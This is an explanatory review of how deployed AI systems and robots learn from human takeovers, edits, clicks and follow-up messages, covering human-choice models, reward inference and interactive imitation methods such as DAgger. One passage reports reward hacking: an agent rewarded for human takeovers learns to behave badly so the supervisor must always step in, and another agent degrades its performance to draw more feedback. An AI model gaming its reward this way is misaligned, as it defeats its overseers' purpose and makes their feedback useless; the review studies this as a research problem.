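# Learning from human interventions and implicit user feedback in deployed AI systems

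## Signals from use and supervision, and the loop that learns from them

After release, some AI systems keep learning from the people who use or supervise them. In one typical case, a person supervising a car that is learning to drive grabs the wheel when the car drifts towards the verge. In another, a programmer keeps the first half of a function that a coding assistant wrote and deletes the rest. Both people have judged the machine's work, although they acted to stay on the road or get working code rather than to label data. A computer can record what they did and train on it.

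Both cases have real counterparts. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to follow a lane by having it maximise the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control. Starting from random parameters and using images from a single camera, the car learned the task in a handful of training episodes. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its Copilot coding assistant, unless users opted out. GitHub's list of the data it uses, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions* (2026), includes outputs "accepted or modified by you", which would seem to cover a half-deleted function.

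### Terms

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on request or through a rating control, such as a score, a label or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a person produces for their own purposes and that someone else interprets as a judgement. The programmer's deletion is implicit, whereas clicking a thumbs-down button beside the same code would be explicit. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), *m* is whatever the system measures of the person. Explicit feedback can be used for training as it stands, $\phi(m)=m$, but implicit feedback must first pass through an interpreting function, $\phi_\theta(m)\neq m$. The paper distinguishes the two by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, which makes the driver's case hard to classify. The driver grabs the steering wheel deliberately, but the feedback is implicit if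 judged by purpose, because the driver is trying to avoid the ditch and not to rate the car.

An intervention is any act by which a supervisor interrupts the system. In a takeover, the supervisor also controls the system for a while and so shows it what to do, whereas an emergency stop only halts it. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) call human involvement active when a person watches the system act during training and may step in at any moment. Involvement is passive when people rank recorded behaviour afterwards or help only when the machine asks. The difference matters to passengers in a car that is still learning, because under passive involvement nobody overrules a bad manoeuvre that the car has failed to flag.

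The other terms come from machine learning. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action or word: from camera image to steering angle for the car, from the text so far to the next piece of text for the assistant. A reward is a number that training tries to make as large as possible in total, such as metres driven without a takeover. Reinforcement learning lets the system try actions and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

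$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates that total in advance. Written $Q(s,a)$, it is the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and carrying on from there, so a good value function for the car gives a low number to steering left beside a left-hand kerb, before the wheel has touched anything. Imitation learning needs no reward. It trains the policy to copy what a person did, for instance the driver's steering during the takeover or the programmer's final version of the function.

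Researchers worked with both kinds of feedback well before language models arrived. In the 2000s several groups trained software agents and robot dogs with rewards given by a person. In *TAMER*, by Knox and Stone (2008), trainers watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The program learned to predict the trainer's reward and chose the move with the highest prediction. It cleared about 66 lines by its third game, when three of the four self-taught programs it was compared with had cleared none. After 1,500 games or more, though, the self-taught programs reached thousands or hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained program ever did. Early work on implicit feedback took place in web search. Joachims (2002) proposed training search engines on logs of users' clicks instead of experts' relevance judgements. Joachims,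 Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, used eye-tracking to test how well clicks indicate relevance. They concluded that a click is a poor measure of a result's absolute relevance but a decent measure of its relevance compared with other results. Someone who passes over the second result and clicks the third has probably looked at both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched those of human judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, later built a chatbot that kept its partner's replies as examples to imitate when it estimated that the partner was satisfied, and otherwise asked, "What should I have said instead?"

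### What the signals can and cannot mean

Each signal below has an obvious interpretation and at least one competing one. The last column matters when choosing a training method, because a system can copy a better action only if someone has shown it one.

| Signal | What it may mean | What else could cause it | Does it show a better action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The system was in danger or doing badly | Nerves, impatience, a late reaction to an earlier mistake | Yes, while the person has control |
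| Emergency stop | Harm was close | A false alarm, or a hazard that the system did not create | No |
| No intervention | The behaviour was acceptable | Inattention, or no time to react | No; at most it confirms the action taken |
| Rephrased request | The answer missed the point | The user has learned to ask better, or wants something slightly different | Partly; it states the goal more clearly |
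| Complaint | The answer was wrong or ignored an instruction | A personal taste, or the user's own mistake | Only if a correction comes with it |
| Thanks | The answer worked | Politeness about a failure, or ignorance of the outcome | No; at most it confirms |
| Edit | The changed part was wrong or unwanted | A change of plan, or house style | Yes |
| Acceptance | The output was good enough to keep | Haste, misplaced trust, or a plan to fix it later | No; at most it confirms |
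| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user had what they needed, or the phone rang | No |
| Silence | The user had no objection | The user has left, is tired of responding, or cannot tell | No |

The rows for doing nothing are the most contentious. Peng and colleagues take a lack of intervention as a sign that the car's behaviour matches what the person wants. In Knox and Stone's system, the absence of a button press counts as no feedback at all, because the trainer may have left the program to run on its own. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out that trainers may also tire of giving feedback. The two treatments conflict less than they seem to, because a person in a moving car has a strong motive to watch and act, while a person in front of a Tetris board has hardly any. The same inactivity is therefore better evidence in the car, though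 it is still weak evidence about small faults that do not seem worth grabbing the wheel for.

In conversation, the difficulty is more in deciding how widely a remark applies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets something else and writes, "I said YES or NO only." That message shows both what was wrong and how to fix it. But when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, the correction applies only to that user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who give the recipe example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sorted critical feedback in real chats into repeated or rephrased requests, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for clarification. They then had a language model decide which cases should change the answer for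 everyone who asks the same question. It selected 47.9%, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of the 165 verdicts reviewed. So roughly half of the feedback, even if correctly detected, would be wrong as a general lesson. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that a single message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any.

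A user's thanks can mislead a system even when it interprets them correctly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models on attempts that a separate model had selected based on simulated users' reactions. In one experiment, the users could see the conversation but couldn't check whether the agent had done the task, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the user had thanked the agent. The separate model had correctly identified these users as satisfied, but they didn't know the agent had failed.

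### The loop

Learning from such signals runs in a circle:

1. The system acts. The car steers, or the assistant proposes code.
2. The person responds by taking the wheel, deleting lines or doing nothing.
3. Software converts the response into a training signal, which may be an example to copy or a reward, or discards it as uninformative.
4. Training changes the policy, and the changed system goes back to the same person or to others.

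In Kongsilp's experiments, the learning loop runs once a day. The model attempts thirty tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge then selects the attempts worth learning from, and overnight training adjusts a small set of added weights while the base model stays fixed. The updated model starts the next day's tasks.

This circle separates the subject from ordinary supervised learning, where somebody collects a dataset once and the model's behaviour cannot alter it. Peng and colleagues write down what happens instead when a person can take over. Let $\mu_n(s)$ be the action that the learning system proposes in situation $s$, and let $I$ equal 1 if the person intervenes and 0 if not. The actions that reach the road, and so the record of what happened next, come from the mixture

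$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\big(1-I(s,\mu_n(s))\big)\,\delta\big(a-\mu_n(s)\big)+I(s,\mu_n(s))\,\pi_h(a\mid s),$$

in which $\delta$ stands for carrying out the proposal exactly and $\pi_h$ is the person's own way of driving. Every update to the system changes $\mu_n$. That changes which situations the car gets into (so that errors can compound), and it changes when the person steps in. Once the car no longer drifts towards the verge, the driver stops demonstrating how to recover from a drift. Older examples of recovery remain in storage, but they are now off-policy data, meaning that another version of the system or a person produced them; data from the version now in training are on-policy.

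Chatbots have the same dependence. Hancock and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on its own past replies can reinforce its failures, so they trained theirs to imitate only what the human partner said.

The person giving feedback changes too, which is easier to overlook. Knox and Stone note that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so a move that earned praise early on may earn none later; they recommend learning methods that give recent feedback more weight. Search users also adapt. When Joachims and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's results, people clicked on results that were on average less relevant (a mean rank of 2.45 by the judges' ordering, against 2.10 with the normal order). The clicks reflected the results on offer, not a new preference for worse pages. Users also learned to search. When someone reworded a query, the new top result was more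 relevant than the old one in 69.4% of the pairs. It would be wrong to read this as progress in the search engine, since only the query had changed.

A learning system can change how much feedback it gets. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which an agent was made to perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down, which drew more feedback. A reward can also encourage this kind of behavior unintentionally. Peng and colleagues tested a reward of +1 for human actions during a takeover, and found in a preliminary experiment that the policy learned nothing useful however much the person helped. Their explanation is that the agent can collect the reward by behaving badly all the time, so that the human always has to take control. Raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking.

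### Why developers use these signals anyway

The plainest reason to learn from use is that it provides training data with little extra work. To fit a general-purpose robot model to a new task, developers usually collect hundreds of expert demonstrations by remote control. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes this bottleneck as slow and expensive outside the laboratory. People who use the robot will correct it anyway. Search clicks likewise come in large quantities and require no extra effort from the user.

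The other reason is that paid annotators and scripted conversations differ from the people and requests that a system meets after release. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, favor learning from ordinary users for this reason, since they are the closest available sample of future users, but note that they may not want to bother rating anything. Users also know things that the model does not. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests on real conversations, a large model resolved the issue in 70% of cases when it revised its answer without seeing the user's feedback, and in 89% when it saw the feedback. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

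Companies also report gains. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's chief product officer says that data from Microsoft employees had already led to higher acceptance rates in internal testing. But acceptance is one of the ambiguous signals in the table, and the rate could rise because suggestions are better or because they look more plausible.

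Developers who learn from deleted lines or abandoned chats cannot choose what the feedback is about, as they can with a rating form. Bıyık objects to methods that treat every intervention as the same penalty, because they discard information about how the person corrected the robot and what the person was trying to achieve. Optimising a proxy that looks harmless in the logs can also have bad results. When Pang and colleagues selected chatbot replies by how likely the user was to answer, which can favour provocative replies, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and human evaluators liked the results no better than before.

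*UPSHIFT* (2026), a study of personalising language models from users' follow-up messages, identifies the underlying problem as satisfaction being a judgement in the user's mind that no algorithm observes directly. A follow-up may correct the last answer or just continue the task, and the user's goals may have changed in between. Every method that learns from behaviour therefore relies on a human model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want and what the system did, whether or not its designers wrote it down.

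## What a takeover, a reply or a silence says about what a person wants

In the most common human model, people are noisily rational: they usually choose the better option, and they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this assumption to interpret a wide range of things that a person might do around a robot. Let $C$ be the set of options open to the person, and let $r(c)$ be the reward of what the robot does if the person picks option $c$. The probability of a choice then grows exponentially with its reward:

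$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\eta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\eta\, r(c')}}.$$

The number $\eta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\eta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\eta$ grows their mistakes disappear. If stopping a robot is worth one unit more than letting it carry on, a person presses the stop button 73% of the time at $\eta=1$ and 99% of the time at $\eta=5$.

A learner uses the formula to infer the reward function from the observed choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and applies Bayes' rule, $P(r\mid c,C)\propto P(c\mid r,C)\,P(r)$, which shifts probability towards the candidates under which that choice was more likely.

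### Options, including the option of doing nothing

To apply the formula, a designer has to fill in the options that the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's movements. Jeon and colleagues do this for many kinds of feedback, including these four:

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the options mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Off: it stays where it is. Nothing: it completes its planned path |
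| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it further, less far or another way | The planned path bends smoothly through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes | The opposite | Reward: the path it took. Punishment: the path the person had expected |

Silence also counts as a choice in this scheme. Someone who could have switched the robot off and didn't has chosen its planned path over a halt, so reward functions that score the plan above halting become more probable. The options a person didn't choose also clarify what an instruction means. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would presumably have asked for that. The type of feedback is informative too. If a person hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm,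 a nudge was probably not enough.

Modeling supervision as a choice between stopping the robot and doing nothing works badly over long periods, though, because real supervisors mostly leave a machine alone unless they have a reason to intervene. When stopping and continuing are equally good, the formula gives the person a 50% chance of pressing the button. A learner that applied it at every moment would predict constant stops from an indifferent supervisor, and would count one minute without a stop as overwhelming evidence that the robot was doing well.

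### When supervisors step in

A threshold deals with this problem. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, a method that trains a robot to avoid interventions, simulate a supervisor who steps in when their own action looks better than the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$:

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_h)>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_r)+\delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

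Here $a_h$ is what the supervisor would do in situation $s$, $a_r$ is what the robot is doing, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the value function the supervisor uses to judge both. A typical $\beta$ is 0.95, so the simulated supervisor misses 5% of the bad moments and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones. The rule separates judgement from skill, since a person may see that a robot is about to miss the hole without being able to hit it themselves. Luo and colleagues concede that real people may behave differently from the simulated supervisor. When they gave the simulated supervisor a less accurate value function, the robot learned a worse policy.

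The rule also takes for granted that the supervisor knows what the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, drop that assumption. Their example is a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who grabs the controls is acting on a prediction, and they are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. MILE therefore includes the person's expectations and the effort of stepping in:

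$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

The policy $\pi_h$ describes what the person would do, with noisily rational choices, $\hat\pi$ is what they expect from the robot, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. The gap is how much better they expect to do than the robot. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the gap minus $c$ into the probability that they step in, which is 50% when the gap equals the effort. If $c=2$ and a supervisor expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would, they step in only 2.3% of the time.

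The robot can't observe $\pi_h$ or $\hat\pi$, so MILE trains a neural network for each. The network for $\pi_h$ is also the robot's new policy. MILE needs no separate value function, because for a noisily rational person the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. In the robot-arm tasks, half of the training loss penalises wrong predictions of whether the person would step in at each moment, and the other half penalises departures from what the person did while in control. The robot therefore learns something even when the person doesn't step in and show it an action.

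Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with five alternatives on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. MILE matched or beat all of them with data from fifteen episodes. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula, an advantage it may not have with people. On a real arm supervised by a person, MILE reached 80% success at fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole after four rounds of three trials each, while the imitation methods barely improved.

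A study with ten participants on the same task tested the human model more directly. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, and MILE's formula predicted when they would do so better than a constant guess of "no intervention" or a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. This is decent evidence for the formula's general shape, although the participants were all aged 20 to 28 and worked on one task. It is weaker evidence about $c$. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand, from 3 for the lunar lander to 150 for pressing a button, so it does not measure any particular person's reluctance to step in.

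### A driver and Bayes' rule

An invented example shows how much depends on the human model. Suppose a car drives badly in 5% of moments. The driver takes over in 90% of the bad moments and, out of nerves, in 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{takeover})=\frac{0.05\times0.90}{0.05\times0.90+0.95\times0.02}=\frac{0.045}{0.064}\approx 70\%,$$

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no takeover})=\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.05\times0.10+0.95\times0.98}=\frac{0.005}{0.936}\approx 0.5\%.$$

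Now suppose the driver becomes less attentive and catches only 40% of the bad moments. A takeover then means a 51% chance that the car was driving badly, and no takeover means a 3.1% chance. Out of 1,000 moments, 30 bad ones now pass without a takeover, up from 5, although the car drives the same way as before. A learner that still assumed an attentive driver would underestimate the risk in moments without a takeover by a factor of about six. It would also overestimate the chance that a takeover means bad driving, because nearly half of the takeovers are now nervous ones.

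Because acceptable moments are so common, even a low rate of needless takeovers can produce a large share of all takeovers. If the driver behaved like Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor, with $\beta=0.95$, they would take over in 5% of acceptable moments, and exactly half of all takeovers would fall on acceptable driving.

### What these models assume about the person

All of these models, and the calculation, lean on conditions that a real supervisor may not meet:

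- The person is paying attention, so that doing nothing is a decision.
- They react promptly, so that the signal lines up with the action that caused it.
- They know how things turned out, as Kongsilp's simulated users did not.
- Their standards stay the same while the system learns.
- They respond to the behaviour in front of them and are not trying to manipulate the training.

Reaction time is the easiest of these to measure. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. They compensated by crediting feedback to the action six steps earlier and spreading some of it over older actions. A takeover probably takes longer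 than a button press, since the person has to get hold of the controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that a supervisor may also wait on purpose to see how the robot fails before taking control, a delay that a model looking only at the current situation cannot represent and a fixed time shift cannot correct.

In MILE's formula, a supervisor who over-trusts the robot has an over-optimistic $\hat\pi$, which shrinks the gap and lowers the chance of a takeover even if they watch the robot constantly. Their silence then reflects their expectations of the robot more than its behaviour. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that supervisors have an accurate picture of the robot, and they showed participants three runs of the initial policy before the study. They leave the effect of mistaken expectations to future work, so MILE's results do not measure how much harm over-trust does.

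There is better evidence that people's standards change with the learner's past behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider between punishment and praise, recorded as a number from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but was not the shortest. The first step of that route received an average rating of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been passable, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

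MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as a judgement relative to the current policy $\pi$, using what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the learner carries on as it does now. Once the learner always takes action $a$, the two terms are equal and the advantage is zero, so praise fades just as the lesson sinks in. A second-best action earns praise from the trainer of a poor learner and criticism from the trainer of a good one.

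A method that treats feedback as a fixed score can fail when a trainer rewards the same behaviour less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER, which Knox and Stone had tried on Tetris, to train a small wheeled robot to stay put near a ball. The trainer first gave many rewards in quick succession for staying, and later only one. TAMER treated the smaller total as a lower value for staying, and the robot drove off. The researchers' own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. One of the researchers did all the training, so this is more an illustration than a measured comparison.

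Several earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they tire or because the learner no longer needs it. Fatigue cannot easily explain why trainers here praised the first step of the third round in one group and punished it in the others, though it may still matter in longer sessions.

Supervisors of cars may well raise their standards in the same way, and take over for a wobble they would have let pass a month earlier. A steady takeover rate would then hide improvements in the car. The usual theory helps little here because it assumes the person doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies people who are still learning what to do, notes that a body of earlier work on modelling human feedback assumes fixed behaviour.

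### Follow-up messages

In conversation the options are nearly endless, since a user could have typed anything. *UPSHIFT* makes do with a weaker assumption, which it calls the implicit-preference hypothesis: follow-ups that carry feedback are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying response. If $x_0$ is the original request, $x_t$ is a later message, $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the replies before and after that message, and $R_u$ is the user's satisfaction, then

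$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t,x_0)-R_u(Y_{t-1},x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\text{ carries feedback}\big]>0.$$

The hypothesis gives only an average direction, so any single follow-up remains ambiguous. It also can't be used to interpret silence, because it covers only messages that carry feedback.

Many conversations with the same person can make up for some of this vagueness. For each user, *UPSHIFT* records how a language model's internal activations change between the first reply and a revised one, and averages the changes across conversations. Averaging should largely cancel one-off corrections and preserve lasting preferences, such as a taste for step-by-step derivations. Adding the average change to the model's activations on new topics raised the rating of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. In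 a smaller check with five users, changes computed from the user's own conversations scored roughly 32 to 72 points higher than changes computed from other users' conversations. But a language model simulated all forty users, and another language model with access to the same user profiles judged the replies. The experiment shows that the method can learn from consistent users, but real users who change their minds or lose patience would be a harder test.

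### Inferring goals with the wrong model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. It can go wrong when the system misjudges which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

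Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on simulated robots that had to cross a grid containing lava. Some errors were harmless on average. The gains and losses cancel exactly if the best option is both open to the person and on the robot's list, and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. The damage was worst when the robot's list included a best option that the person didn't have and left out others that they did. The average loss of reward was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list contained everything the person could do. In the worst cases, the person chose the least bad path available to them, but it was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they wanted to take long paths through lava.

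Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list of options. That reduces the risk of the worst error, but it doesn't help in the shopper's case, where there were fewer real options than the robot assumed. An inattentive driver is in the same position. If they are looking at a phone, taking over isn't really an option, and the noisily rational formula gives the only option left, doing nothing, a probability of 1 whatever the reward. Their silence should therefore leave the learner's estimate unchanged, but a learner that assumes they could have intervened will count it as approval.

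The other kind of error concerns how people choose among their options. Misjudging only how random their choices are seems fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a person who is more or less random than the learner assumes behaves like one whose reward has been scaled down or up. The resulting shortfall in their behaviour, as the learner would score it, has an upper bound proportional to $(\eta_{\text{true}}/\eta_{\text{assumed}}-1)^2$, where $\eta$ sets how random the choices are. A 10% error in $\eta$ makes this factor only 0.01.

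Mistaking a systematic bias for randomness is more serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because they never considered the bigger one further away. A learner that assumes the person is rational apart from random errors will infer that the two rewards are about equally good. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the person's irrationality.

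Theorists disagree about how worrying this is. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a human model can be as close to the truth as you like and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their proof needs a perverse kind of person, though, whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe. With better-behaved people, they show that

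$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the squared error in the numbers $\theta$ that define the reward. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ lies from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, and $k$ is a positive constant. The bound requires, roughly, that improving chocolate does not make a person who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla.

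Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing a lunar lander game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this real behaviour. The study represented the real behaviour with a single policy that imitated the pooled play of all ten people, which hides differences between them.

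Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Much of the difference between the two papers comes from which cases they rule out. Hong and colleagues set aside cases in which several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, and they point to a simple navigation problem in which even their chocolate-and-vanilla condition fails. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. Their optimism seems reasonable for a bias that someone has identified and can model, but much less so for a driver's unnoticed lapses.

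### Learning the human model from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers have tried to reduce such errors, either by adding detail to the human model by hand or by learning it from behaviour. The second approach is appealing because nobody has to list people's biases in advance. But Hong and colleagues report that when Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, they found it difficult without knowing beforehand what the biases were.

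The driver example shows why. With lapsed attention, the driver takes over in 3.9% of all moments. An attentive driver who catches 90% of the bad moments would take over at the same rate in a better car, one that drives badly only 2.2% of the time. The takeover rate alone cannot distinguish a better car with an attentive driver from a worse car with a distracted one, and collecting more takeovers only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. MILE can infer more because it fixes the form of the human model in advance and assumes that the supervisor is a competent judge with an accurate picture of the robot. To test such assumptions, a developer needs evidence other than the takeovers, such as camera recordings of where the driver is looking, or a reviewer who checks a random sample of moments without a takeover and marks those where the driver should have taken over.

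## Learning from takeovers by copying corrections and assigning values

A takeover gives the system an example of better behaviour, and the most obvious way to use it is to copy it. The methods in this section treat whatever the person did during the takeover as right and, in some cases, whatever the person overrode as wrong. They mostly ignore why the person stepped in.

### Why copied driving drifts

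Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, needs no takeovers. For example, a developer records a good driver and trains a policy to predict the driver's action from the camera image. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recording contains few examples of steering back. When the trained policy makes a small steering error, the car reaches a position that the recording hardly covers. This makes another error more likely, which takes the car even further from the training data.

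Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose that the policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert meets, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that each step costs at most 1. In the worst case, a single error leaves the policy lost for the rest of the task. An error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ of them, so the expected total cost $J$ obeys

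$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Take an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a drive of 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. The extra cost can then be as high as 100, and doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit. For some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the places where the learner actually ends up:

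1. The expert drives, and the first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. That policy drives. For every situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and training starts again on the whole collection.
4. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

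$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could have achieved over all the situations visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 5 and $\epsilon_N$ is again 1 in 10,000, the middle term for the 1,000-step drive is 0.5, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles this term.

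The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and then the bound is no better than the one for plain copying. This can happen when a mistake sends a car over a cliff, since even an expert driver can't recover from that. The two error rates also refer to different situations. Copying a driver in the middle of the lane may be easier than copying one who is correcting a skid, so $\epsilon_N$ could well be larger than $\epsilon$.

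### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward to run with a human expert. In driving, the expert must either say how they would steer a car that isn't obeying them or accept a version in which control switches randomly between them and the learner. Peng and colleagues call this switching unrealistic with a real person. The switching also lets a bad early policy cause collisions.

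Human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the switching to the supervisor. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, set out the loop that human-gated imitation methods share:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the person decides whether to let it through.
2. If they intervene, the car carries out their action, and the computer stores it with the situation in a human buffer.
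3. If they don't, the car carries out its own action, which goes into a separate buffer.
4. Training adjusts the policy to reproduce the actions in the human buffer.

Human-gated DAgger doesn't use the separate buffer. It learns only from the person's actions, so it learns nothing from an hour of its own faultless driving. It also doesn't record which action the person rejected.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues proposed in 2020, also learns by copying, but it keeps the stretches where nobody intervened. It samples equally from corrections and uninterrupted stretches, so that minutes of routine driving don't outweigh a few seconds of correction. Later papers describe IWR inconsistently. Cai and colleagues list it among methods that ignore the learner's own data, while Peng and colleagues criticize only human-gated DAgger for this. Copying a stretch because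 nobody interrupted it assumes that the supervisor approved of it, so the learner also copies any mistakes that a distracted supervisor misses.

Peng and colleagues also criticise IWR for not discouraging the actions that people overrode and for treating each step separately. A correction at the kerb therefore teaches the policy what to do at the kerb, but not how to change the steering three seconds earlier that took the car there.

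### Letting the system ask for help

Human gating requires someone to watch the whole time. Robot-gated methods try to avoid this by having the system decide when to hand over control. Ensemble-DAgger trains several policies on the same data and calls the person when the variance of the policies' proposed actions exceeds a fixed threshold. ThriftyDAgger also uses variance, and requires the developer to set a target rate of interventions. In both, the person keeps control until the policy's proposed action $a_r$ is close enough to the person's action $a_h$, $\|a_r-a_h\|^2\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ here is a tolerance that the developer sets.

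Disagreement among policies is a poor guide to danger. Cai and colleagues give two examples from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the learner needed an intervention, but the variance among policies stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In the other, the learner could already take a curve safely, but high variance triggered a request. With a fixed threshold, the system may keep asking for help in situations it has mastered.

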